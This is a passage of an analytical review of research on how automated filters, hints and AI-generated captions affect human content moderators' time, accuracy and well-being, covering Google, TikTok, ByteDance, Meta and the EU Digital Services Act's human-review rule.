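The 14% and 20% time savings apply only to videos that broke a rule. Only 13% to 20% of the videos with hints in the test set did, so the figures exclude at least 80% of them. It was on these excluded videos that moderators most often had to decide the model was wrong. If a fifth of hinted videos broke a rule and all reviews took equally long without hints, a 3.5% slowdown on videos that broke no rule would cancel a 14% saving on those that did. Google's study therefore doesn't show whether hints save time overall.

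Deodhar and colleagues saw little sign that moderators relied too much on the hints. Of the violating segments that moderators submitted, 56% didn't overlap with any hint, which is good evidence that they kept looking elsewhere. Moderators also accepted 35% of the hints, close to the 40% precision the researchers had aimed for. This is weaker evidence, because moderators could accept about the right number of hints but still choose wrong ones. If 40 of 100 hints are correct, the 35 that a moderator accepts could include 15 false alarms.

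The improved decisions make the second possibility less likely. But the experienced reviewers seem to have seen the hints too, since the researchers describe them as looking beyond the hints. So the test, like VideoModerator's pilot, could have missed mistakes that both reviewers made.

The new labels also improved the models. Over three months, moderators supplied about 12% more examples of violations in three policy areas, and the models' scores on a combined measure of precision and recall rose by 5% to 9%. Google tested the models on labels from reviews without suggested segments. This avoids the problem Schroeder and colleagues found, where a model looks better because its suggestions influenced the labels.

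### Fewer views of unwanted livestreams

Companies more often measure what users see than how moderators work. *Dynamic Content Moderation in Livestreams* (Yew, Xu and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) describes a TikTok system that splits livestreams into 20-second clips and checks each clip in two ways. A classifier checks for known kinds of violation, such as films or major sports events shown on unofficial streams. A second set of models compares the clip with past violations, and the system links a stream to an earlier one only after finding several matches in the same order.

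In a long-running test on separate groups of users, the classifier reduced views of unwanted livestreams by about 4%, and matching reduced them by another 2% to 4%. The total reduction of 6% to 8% benefits users, but it doesn't show whether moderators had more or less work, because views can fall when software removes streams sooner or when people review more of them.

For one of the shorter tests, Yew and colleagues report that an upgrade reduced views by 1.2%, which is outside their 95% interval of 0.087% to 0.148%. One of the figures may have a misplaced decimal point or use a different unit.

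TikTok sets the threshold for automatic action at 90% precision and has moderators check detections between 70% and 85% precision first. Each percentage is the share of correct flags among everything above a threshold, including the clearest violations. Because those are handled automatically, the precision of the moderators' queue is lower and can fall below 70%, as in the earlier hate speech example. The classifier's recall at each threshold can be used to calculate how many flags between the two thresholds are correct, here for 1,000 violating clips.

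| | Above the 85% threshold | Above the 70% threshold | Between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 629 | 756 | 127 |
| False alarms | 111 | 324 | 213 |
| Precision | 85% | 70% | 37% |

Moderators would therefore see about five false alarms for every three violations. If they also checked the clips between the 85% and 90% thresholds, about half their queue would be violations. The calculation uses test results for single clips, and the live queue may differ.

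Yew and colleagues report that checking a clip takes about 0.4 seconds for the classifier and 4 seconds for the matching. They don't report how long moderators take.

### UNIVID's captions

Some companies now want their models to produce output that a person can check. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, criticises older filters for giving human auditors scores with little or no reasoning. The paper's model writes a caption of up to 150 words that describes a video and mentions details that may break a rule. A caption might report that people are riding on the outside of moving trucks, which a moderator could check by looking at the video.

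Yang and colleagues call decisions based on these captions "human-verifiable", but report no test in which moderators used the captions. They tested the captions with another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which divided human-corrected descriptions into separate events and then judged which of those events appeared in UNIVID's captions. The benchmark contained 17,210 videos, about two thirds of which broke a rule.

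UNIVID's captions included 54.3% of the events that made a video a violation. Gemini's captions included 55.1%, at about 19 times the cost, and those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 included 36.1%, partly because it refused to describe some videos. A UNIVID caption that leaves out one violating event may still mention another, so the captions could alert moderators to more than 54.3% of the violating videos. But it would be risky to clear a video because its caption sounds harmless.

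Captions can also mention things that didn't happen. On harmless videos, the human-corrected description supported 82.3% of the events in UNIVID's captions. Some of the other events may have been real details that the description left out. But if a caption invents a detail, a moderator would look for something that isn't in the video. Only a test with moderators could show whether the captions save time overall.

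In the system that Yang and colleagues describe, the captions are used mostly by software. A filter uses them to pick out risky videos, and another model uses them to find the three most similar past violations. After ByteDance launched the new filter, the precision of its moderation system rose from 35.9% to 75.6%, so false alarms fell from 179 to 32 for every 100 correct detections. If the flagged videos go to moderators, they now clear far fewer harmless ones, but they would benefit just as much if they never read a caption.

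The paper's main results come from a simulation, in which the share of views that went to missed violations fell from 0.255% to 0.146% and the rate of excessive enforcement fell from 35.4% to 22.3%. These figures, like the rise in precision, measure the whole system's accuracy and can't show whether its outputs are easier to check.

### Filters that are strict on purpose

A platform may want its filter to be too strict, although Pinterest and ByteDance treat false alarms as errors to reduce. For *Human–algorithm interactions in platform governance*, Zhao and Zhang (2026) observed work at three large Chinese platforms and interviewed staff. The platforms trained their filters to be overly strict in the first screening to satisfy the government, and moderators then judged the flagged posts more flexibly. Moderators had to weigh the risk of punishment by the authorities against the traffic and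 income a post could bring.

Moderators routinely disagree with the filter. If they know it is strict by design, they have less reason to wonder whether they missed something when a flag seems wrong. But even when they know why the filter flagged a post, they still have to decide whether it is safe to publish, and that could be the harder decision. They may also hesitate to clear a post they are fairly sure is safe if the platform could be punished for it.

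Zhao and Zhang see the arrangement as largely positive. They say the filters help moderators with different priorities understand both the government's demands and the company's interests, and that moderators' corrections change the models and the written guidelines. There must be a limit to how many corrections the filters can incorporate, though, since a filter that adopted all of them would be too lenient for its original purpose. The study is based on observation and interviews and doesn't measure how long moderators spend on such decisions.

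### Time and effort that companies don't report

Other companies report similar figures. In *Filter-And-Refine* (2025), Wang, Shi and colleagues found that a new system at TikTok took 41% more automatic actions and improved precision by 19% in a live test covering 12 kinds of violation. It saved computing power by filtering out 97.5% of videos before they reached its most demanding model. *Self-Evolving LLMs via Continual Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that a new model raised Tencent's "stripping rate", the share of items that software approves or blocks without review, by 15.3% in an offline test on its video platform. Dobi and colleagues found that a language model labelled Pinterest's samples about 15 times faster than human reviewers, with decisions of similar quality.

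Deciding more cases automatically reduces the number of reviews but, like routing by uncertainty, probably leaves moderators with harder cases. If Pinterest cut its review hours by 27% along with the number of reviews, its costs would fall, but moderators' mental effort per hour would rise.

Average review times can also hide delays that occur when moderators disagree with the model, because a display that causes these delays may still save time overall, as in the earlier example.

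Companies probably already have much of the data needed to measure the burden on moderators. According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), Meta's system for ordering its review queue takes review time into account. Google recorded how long reviews took and which hints moderators rejected. It could compare review times for videos with accepted and rejected hints, though rejected hints may come from harder videos. Hiding the hints on a random selection of videos would give a fairer comparison, especially for false alarms.

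Measuring mental effort would require a separate measure, such as the short workload questionnaire that Irons and colleagues used, but none of these companies reports one. Meta's 2026 error figures count wrong decisions, so they don't measure the effort moderators put into reaching correct ones.

The published results probably also favour tools that worked. In most of these papers, a company's engineers evaluated a system they had built, and a company has little reason to publish a test in which moderators became slower or more tired. The volunteers who asked to switch off the toxicity model on Reddit were free to refuse it, and similar complaints from paid moderators are less likely to appear in an engineering paper.

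## What moderators, platform staff and case records report

Moderators can explain what platforms don't measure, such as why they want to understand a flag and what makes their work tiring. They are less reliable on how much time a tool saves. In the Snapchat experiment, for example, far more moderators preferred the tagged phrases than worked faster with them.

### Why moderators want to understand a flag

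In August and September 2021, researchers in Germany watched twelve people who had moderated public discussions try a dashboard with a toxicity filter, and then interviewed them. Most worked for public authorities, public broadcasters' news sites or organisers of citizen consultations. The participants thought aloud while moderating a copy of a real debate about gender equality. They could remove each flagged comment, reply to it publicly or reject the flag. The filter was mediocre, with an F1 score of about 65%, and the participants had no figures for its accuracy.

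All twelve brought up transparency themselves. They wanted it for five different reasons:

- to see why the filter had flagged a comment and compare that with their own view
- to get through long comments faster by reading only the important words
- to understand the software well enough to control and improve it
- to tell users why a moderator had removed their comment
- to explain the rules to everyone else in the discussion

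Only the first reason is directly about deciding whether the model or the moderator is right. Moderators would still have to explain removals to users even if the filter were never wrong. The second reason can conflict with the first, because a moderator who reads only the highlighted words can't tell whether the rest of the comment changes their meaning.

One participant described this conflict after seeing a mock-up that highlighted the words behind each flag. At first they felt they needed to read the whole comment and understand its context, but they said that after two minutes they no longer felt like doing that and were grateful for the highlights. They said they would block the longer example "right away without second thoughts".

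All the participants liked the highlights, mainly because they thought they could decide faster with them, but the researchers didn't measure decision speed. A second mock-up asked moderators whether they agreed with each flag, so that the filter could learn from their answers. Five people preferred the highlights, four preferred giving feedback, and three wanted both or thought that each depended on the other. Some objected that feedback would be extra work for people already short of time. Four didn't realise that the second mock-up was asking for feedback.

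Hardly any moderators relied only on their own impression or only on the filter. They also asked colleagues, checked their organisation's guidelines, or considered whether users had reported the comment. These checks took time, but they made the filter's mistakes easier to accept because moderators didn't have to trust the filter completely.

Others stopped paying attention to the filter. One participant gave up on it after three flags that seemed wrong and went back to reading and judging everything alone. That is very little evidence, because a filter right four times out of five would average three false alarms in its first 15 flags. People who don't know how often a filter is right apparently judge it by whatever they can see. Another participant trusted the filter less after noticing a spelling mistake in the dashboard.

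Most participants also assumed the software worked from a list of forbidden words, although the researchers had told them it used AI. Highlighting single words could reinforce that mistake, and a moderator who makes it may dismiss a correct flag on an insult that contains no rude words.

These interviews are good evidence that some moderators care about opacity, but the participants came from institutions that had volunteered to test the software. They are also strongly expected to protect free speech and justify each removal. Moderators who have only a few seconds for each post may want very different things.

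### Quotas, training and the authority to overrule

Tania Chatterjee, a doctoral student at the University of Queensland and the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, interviewed commercial moderators in India who reviewed posts from the Americas, Europe and the Middle East. According to *Judgement call* (2025), a news release about the research, the moderators routinely received around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, which left 15 to 20 seconds for each.

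A quota like this leaves moderators little time to work out whether they or the model is right. If each disagreement with the model adds 12 seconds, as in the earlier example, a moderator who disagreed with a fifth of 1,500 flags would spend an hour of the shift on disagreements, leaving about 17 seconds an item for everything else. At a precision of 12%, where they would disagree with 81% of the flags, this would take four hours and leave less than ten seconds an item.

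Moderators who must meet the quota can't spend that long, so they probably settle most disagreements by habit, either accepting the flag or going with their first impression. The burden would then appear as mistakes instead of longer reviews, which is another reason a short average review time doesn't prove that opaque outputs are harmless.

Quotas may therefore explain some of the burden on their own, but they also make opacity matter by limiting the time moderators have to check each flag. With five minutes for each post, a moderator could check most flags on short texts without help. But explaining the flags wouldn't necessarily make the work easier, because a company could respond to faster reviews by raising the quota.

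Quality scores may have a similar effect. Companies often have a second person check some of a moderator's decisions. At the company Tang and colleagues studied, this was done for 10% of videos. If a moderator's score depends on matching the second reviewer, and both see the same flag, agreeing with the flag may be the safer choice even when it looks wrong. Commercial moderators must also memorise complicated policies that change often, so some of their uncertainty is about the rules rather than the model.

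*Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026) reviews research from several disciplines and identifies 14 factors that influence whether people are meaningfully involved in semi-automated moderation. Mahlow's institute, the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, has studied human oversight of AI in several fields. Its *AI under supervision* names five influences on people's decisions: how information is presented, the time available, legal liability, economic incentives and personal values. Of these, only the presentation of information clearly concerns opacity. Time and economic incentives are mostly working conditions, while liability affects whether people dare to use their authority. A moderator who expects blame for wrongly clearing a post has a reason to uphold the flag, even if the software explains it well.

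Mahlow also helped write a voluntary code of conduct for platforms, which Kettemann, Mosene and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Trust*, based on consultations with researchers, campaigners, platform representatives and members of the German parliament. One of its ten principles is devoted to transparency and explainability, and another asks for interfaces that moderators can understand. Much of the rest concerns other needs:

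| Need | What the code recommends |
|---|---|
| Authority | Let people pause or override automated systems, and require human review of posts that may be criminal |
| Training | Teach moderators about human rights, cultural context and how to intervene safely |
| Working conditions | Treat mental health as the employer's duty, and design tools to reduce stress |

The code contains recommendations rather than measurements, so the number of principles on a subject doesn't show how much that subject burdens moderators. The authority to overrule the model still belongs on the list, because moderators without it can do little with even an excellent explanation. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe has also called on companies to give moderators comprehensive training and adequate working conditions, including mental healthcare.

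### Distressing material and HateBuffer

According to HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025), the cases left for people after automated filtering are often the most complex and distressing. Platforms frequently outsource this work to countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, where moderators have precarious working conditions.

A more precise filter can make this part of the job worse, because false alarms waste moderators' time but also give them a break from the violations. At 18 seconds a post, a moderator reviews 200 posts an hour. If they read posts in random order at a prevalence of 0.29%, they would see a hateful one about every hour and three quarters. In the earlier queue, with a precision of 12%, they would see about 24 an hour, and if a new filter raised the precision to 50%, they would see 100. If recall stayed the same, the staff as a whole would see no more hate than before,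 but they would see it in fewer hours of review.

Automatic removal can reduce the burden on moderators, as at TikTok, where moderators removed 60% fewer graphic videos. It works best for material that a model can recognise reliably, and hate speech is often too ambiguous for that.

HateBuffer is a prototype that reduces moderators' exposure to hateful language but leaves the decision to them. It hides which group a hateful comment targets, rewrites offensive expressions in milder language, and shows the original wording if the moderator asks for it. In a 2025 test, 80 participants moderated comments on a fictional news site, some with HateBuffer and some without.

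People who used it didn't feel better or less tired than the control group, although in interviews they called it an effective buffer against the hate. They were no less accurate and found slightly more of the hateful comments. One simulated session may be too short to reveal an effect on well-being, which in real moderation depends on months of exposure. But the mismatch between the interviews and the measurements is a reason to be cautious about moderators' praise for any tool, including explanations.

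Participants in the HateBuffer study rated comments as less severe when they saw the milder wording, which could lead to lighter penalties if a platform bases penalties on severity. A moderator who sees only a model's paraphrase also has to trust that it preserved the meaning or spend time opening the original.

Researchers would need to measure distress and mental effort in the same moderators to compare the two. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) describes 12 clinical and research measures they could use for distress, and the countries and languages in which earlier work has validated them.

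For commercial moderators, I would expect quotas and distressing material to matter more than opacity.

Both affect most of the working day, whereas an opaque output matters only when a moderator can see it and has trouble checking it. Researchers studying a fast-growing company early in the COVID-19 pandemic found that moderators' mental stamina depended on autonomy, support from colleagues, financial security and respect within the company. Explaining a model's flags might give moderators a little more autonomy, but it would provide none of the others.

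### Forty-five flags on a speech in parliament

People reviewing a post can disagree with a filter and with each other. In one case, Meta's automated systems flagged a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times as a possible breach of the company's rules on violence and incitement. Two human reviewers then reached opposite decisions, and policy and subject-matter experts later decided there was no violation. Meta referred the case to its Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's content decisions. In 2024, the Board upheld that decision after examining the rules and past decisions and consulting its own experts.

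The flags brought the video to people's attention but didn't settle the matter, since one of the first two reviewers and all the later ones rejected them. The reviewer who found a violation may have given weight to the flags or simply understood the speech that way. The published account doesn't record whether either reviewer knew about the 45 flags, saw a score or a reason, or hesitated before deciding, and it can't show what they would have decided without any flags.

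A reviewer who did know the number could easily have given it too much weight. The filter described earlier flags 95% of violations and 2% of harmless posts, so at a prevalence of 0.29%, a flagged post has a 12% chance of being a violation. A second flag from a filter with independent errors would raise the chance to 87%, and 45 such flags would make a violation almost certain. But if the same model scans the same video 45 times, it will probably make the same mistake each time, and the chance stays close to 12%. To interpret a count like this, moderators need to know whether the flags came from different models or from repeated scans by one model.

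A clearer explanation of the flags might not have helped much. The software could have shown the phrase that triggered them, but the reviewers would still have had to decide what the speaker meant. Most of the extra work came after two reviewers disagreed. If Meta had assigned only one of them, the first decision would have depended on which reviewer got the video. The case is also unusual, because companies have little reason to refer a video to an outside body if their own reviewers can decide it easily.

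### Meta's move to AI enforcement

Meta is now giving many such decisions to language models. *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (March 2026) announced that Meta would introduce more advanced systems over several years, each only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods. In early tests, the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped about 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta wants the software to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, which could spare people some of the most distressing work.

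Employees gave The Guardian a very different account of the change in November, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said that "skeleton teams" remained, that the models struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that the company was taking down posts it should have left up. One employee had repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

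Meta rejected the criticism. It told The Guardian that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average when enforcing its rules, and found 10% more violations. The statement does not include the underlying error rates or a breakdown by language or type of content.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 80 on straightforward posts and 20 on nuanced ones. If the models make 57 mistakes on the straightforward posts and 30 on the nuanced ones, they make 13% fewer overall but 50% more on the nuanced posts. Employees who deal with difficult cases would mostly see the increase. The models could also make more mistakes in total, despite a lower error rate, if they make more decisions than the human reviewers did. With twice as many decisions, a 13% lower error rate would still mean 74% more mistakes.

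The employees spoke anonymously and have seen colleagues lose their jobs, so they may notice the failures more than the successes, but others have reported problems too. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites an insider who told the Financial Times that the models were removing or hiding harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid change. According to heise online, which summarised the same report, critics inside the company also said it lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, which Meta denied. This complaint is the closest to one about opacity, but it concerns how often the models are right, which an explanation attached to a single post wouldn't reveal.

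Replacing reviewers with AI also leaves users, rather than moderators, to contest the model's mistakes, so a wrong removal may stand unless the user appeals. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported in July that Meta's systems were deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that the only way to appeal was often through more AI. In March, Meta had said that people would "continue to play a key role" in appeals over disabled accounts. Both statements could be true if people set the rules for appeals or decide only some of them.

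### The EU rule on complaints

Article 20 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets users challenge platforms' moderation decisions, from hiding one comment to closing an account, as well as decisions to leave content up. Suitably qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not leave them to software alone. The rule doesn't require a person to review every post before the platform removes it.

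The DSA is less clear on whether a person must review every complaint. In Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that supervising the complaint system as a whole is enough. They cite a recital, an introductory passage of the law, which they read as requiring human review of "systems" rather than individual complaints. This reading is possible, but Article 20 itself refers to the decisions, and they accept that individual review could seem the most natural interpretation.

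Their practical objection is stronger. They argue that moderators with demanding quotas can't consider each case carefully and tend to defer to software, so giving them more complaints would mostly lead to more rubber-stamping. The experiments on over-reliance make this plausible. A platform could then formally comply while its staff approved nearly all of the model's decisions.

Platforms have a reason to accept hurried review because they can afford to glance at every complaint but may not be able to afford to investigate each one properly. Griffin and Stallman mention that YouTube removed 1.16 billion comments in three months. If users contested 1% of those removals, the platform would need about 110 full-time reviewers to spend 18 seconds on each complaint, or about 3,700 to spend ten minutes on each.

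Griffin and Stallman propose that a smaller, better-trained and better-paid staff review representative samples of decisions and use what they learn to correct the system. Reviewers would need to understand what triggers a flag, and the software would need to learn from their corrections. Users who lose their whole account should generally still be able to appeal to a person. Reviewers would have time to check whether the model is right, but a user whose post falls outside the sample might never get a human decision. The Act contains almost nothing about moderators' pay, conditions or training, apart from some reporting duties for very large platforms.

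Stenzel and Kettemann (2026) similarly criticise the Act in *Better Together* for overlooking how people and machines influence each other, and propose a code of conduct for the relationship.

Regulators can't detect rubber-stamping from reversal rates alone. If 5% of contested decisions are wrong, perfect reviewers would reverse 5% of them, while reviewers who caught only 40% of the mistakes would reverse 2%. Either rate could result from an accurate model or inattentive reviewers. A better check would be to slip decisions known to be wrong into the complaint queue and count how many the reviewers overturn. If they overturned only 80 of 200, the platform would know that human approval of each decision provided much less protection than it seemed to.
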